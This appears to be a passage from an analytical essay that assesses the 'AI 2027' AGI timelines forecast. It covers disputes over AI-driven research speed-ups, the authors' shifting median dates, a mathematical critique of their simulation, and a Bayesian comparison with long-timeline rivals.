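Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, changed his mind in late November. He argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to do that when its researchers become more productive. Doubling this computing power relative to its trend would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast, so less of the increase would have to come from AI.

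Tadepalli also doubts the polls in which Anthropic employees said AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to overall progress only 1.10–1.12 times as fast.

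The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. But if the true effect is around 1.2, progress on this measure is behind the scenario's 1.45.

His other main point is that, for many people with long timelines, the likelihood ratio between early and late AGI from METR's report is close to 1. METR measured a speed-up only in AI research, which these people accept AI may soon automate. They doubt that this leads quickly to AI that can do everything else, because the data needed to learn other jobs may be hard to collect.

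Mowshowitz takes a position in between, giving slightly less than a 50% chance that an AI able to replace human AI researchers arrives in 2027. Barring a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if it hadn't arrived by the end of 2028. He also says many people who moved their dates sharply in November were making up for updates they should have made months earlier.

An observer who gives weight to both the August grading and METR's report could reasonably put the median date for the superhuman coder around the end of 2027. The spread should be wide, because the disagreement over the speed-up alone moves the date by several months.

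### How the authors' own dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past AGI medians, which makes it possible to see the whole path:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

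The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the AI Futures Project reported that month. The project had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI can complete from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

In November, the most bullish author gave AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That author's median is back in 2027, where Kokotajlo's was in 2022.

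A critic can use the rows from April 2025 to January 2026 to argue that a forecaster is backing down, while a supporter can use those from January to November 2026 to argue that a forecaster is being proved right. Over the whole period, Kokotajlo's median stayed between 2027 and 2030, while Lifland's moved by almost 30 years. Most of Lifland's change came before the scenario was published and brought him closer to Kokotajlo's view.

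FutureSearch noticed that the authors' forecasts had moved towards its own later date during 2025, then "snapped back" in April. FutureSearch also moved its own forecast for the superhuman coder, from 2032 to 2031. It had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction to slow AI companies down. It still thought these obstacles were real, but was less sure how much delay they would cause.

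### The attack on the timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic based their dates partly on a computer simulation. In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of it, and the strongest objection was mathematical.

Part of the simulation extended the trend in how long a task AI could complete, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for all future doublings, however many there are, is

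4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of infinite length by the end of 2028, whatever length it starts from. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks of about ten working years. Getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI in March 2025 could only do tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second, it would need about 52 doublings, or 45 months. Making the starting point 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, so the date depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and hardly at all on what AI could do in March 2025.

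The critic also drew six curves that roughly fitted the past data. The curves' predictions for when superhuman coding would arrive ranged from less than a year away to never.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the graph they had shared didn't represent a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and paid the critic $500. They defended the rest as the least bad model available and still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised version moved the model's two medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The team later found a bug in the code that had overstated how much partly automated research would speed up progress, making one of the dates about nine months too early.

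An observer who accepts the critique should stop treating the simulation as evidence for 2027 and return to whatever they believed before they saw it. The critique doesn't move them to a later date than that, since the critic offered no rival date and thought precise ones would encourage overconfidence. Kokotajlo's early date didn't depend on the simulation either. He had settled on 2027 more than two years before it was published, and the work behind it helped move his date later.

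From the start, Lifland had added two years to the simulation's 2028 median for the superhuman coder, to allow for mistakes he might not have noticed. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had. Three months later he and his colleagues expected AI that could replace human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the flawed simulation's date was too late, and his correction made the forecast less accurate. That wouldn't show that the accelerating curve was right, because a simpler model could also have produced an early date.

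### The earlier essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that described each year from 2022 to 2026. It included training runs costing over $100 million, American limits on chip exports, and chatbots that ordinary people would use every day. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it, and many readers took it seriously because of the 2021 story.

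It also underestimated some developments and overestimated others. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in late 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to have a large effect on politics, but an *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading when few others did. Three things limit how much it supports the 2027 date.

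The successes of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay aren't independent, because most follow from the single belief that larger models would keep getting more useful. People also remember the essay because it turned out well, and have forgotten most of the other stories written about AI that year. The essay covered years in which AI improved steadily and people did the research. *AI 2027* describes similar progress until the end of 2026, and then AI takes over the research. Kokotajlo's record and the grading of 2025 cover only the first kind of progress, so neither shows how well he can predict a takeoff.

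### Scoring the forecast against a long-timelines rival

To see how the next few years could change an observer's trust, suppose that in April 2025 the observer compared Kokotajlo with a rival whose AGI median was mid-2047, close to the date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Suppose also that both forecasts are lognormal with a sigma of 0.7, which puts Kokotajlo's most likely date in spring 2027, matching his modal year. Lifland's published interval for the superhuman coder implies a sigma of about 1.2, so the table uses that for his AGI forecast. It also includes a less confident rival with the same 2047 median and a sigma of 1.2.

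| Outcome | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Rival | Less confident rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by December 2026 | 83% | 86% | Almost 100% | 98% |
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 59% | 75% | 99.9% | 96% |
| AGI arrives during 2028 | 18% | 9% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| No AGI by the end of 2030 | 21% | 53% | 97% | 87% |

The 20 months without AGI so far favour the rival over Kokotajlo by about 1.2 to 1. An observer who began with even odds between the two should now give Kokotajlo a 45% chance of being right, before counting any news about progress.

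If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, many articles will probably say that *AI 2027* was wrong. On these assumptions, the evidence would favour the rival by 1.7 to 1, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 59% chance. His probability would fall to 37%.

If AGI then arrives in 2028, a year later than the title's date, the result would favour Kokotajlo over the rival by about 43 to 1. A reader who began at even odds between the two would become 98% confident in Kokotajlo. The result would favour him over the less confident rival by about 6 to 1, or 86% from even odds, and over Lifland by only 2 to 1.

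If there is still no AGI at the end of 2030, the evidence will favour the rival over Kokotajlo by 4.7 to 1, lowering Kokotajlo's probability to 18%, and will favour Lifland over Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1. Kokotajlo's real forecast probably had a longer tail than a sigma of 0.7 allows, since his 80% interval in early 2026 ran past 2050. If he had given a 35% chance to AGI arriving after 2030, the ratio in the rival's favour would be 2.8 to 1.

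The 43 to 1 ratio for an arrival in 2028 depends on the rival's sigma being 0.7, and few real sceptics have published a spread.

The observer can gather evidence before any of these dates. AI 2027 implies, according to its authors in February, that at the end of 2026 a leading company will have revenue of $55 billion a year and a value of $2.5 trillion, and that AI will complete coding tasks that would take a person about three working weeks 80% of the time. Anyone can check the company figures within weeks, but the task length is becoming difficult to measure as AI improves. Results close to those figures would support the timeline but would be weak evidence about what happens once AI does the research, which is where Kokotajlo and people with long timelines disagree most.
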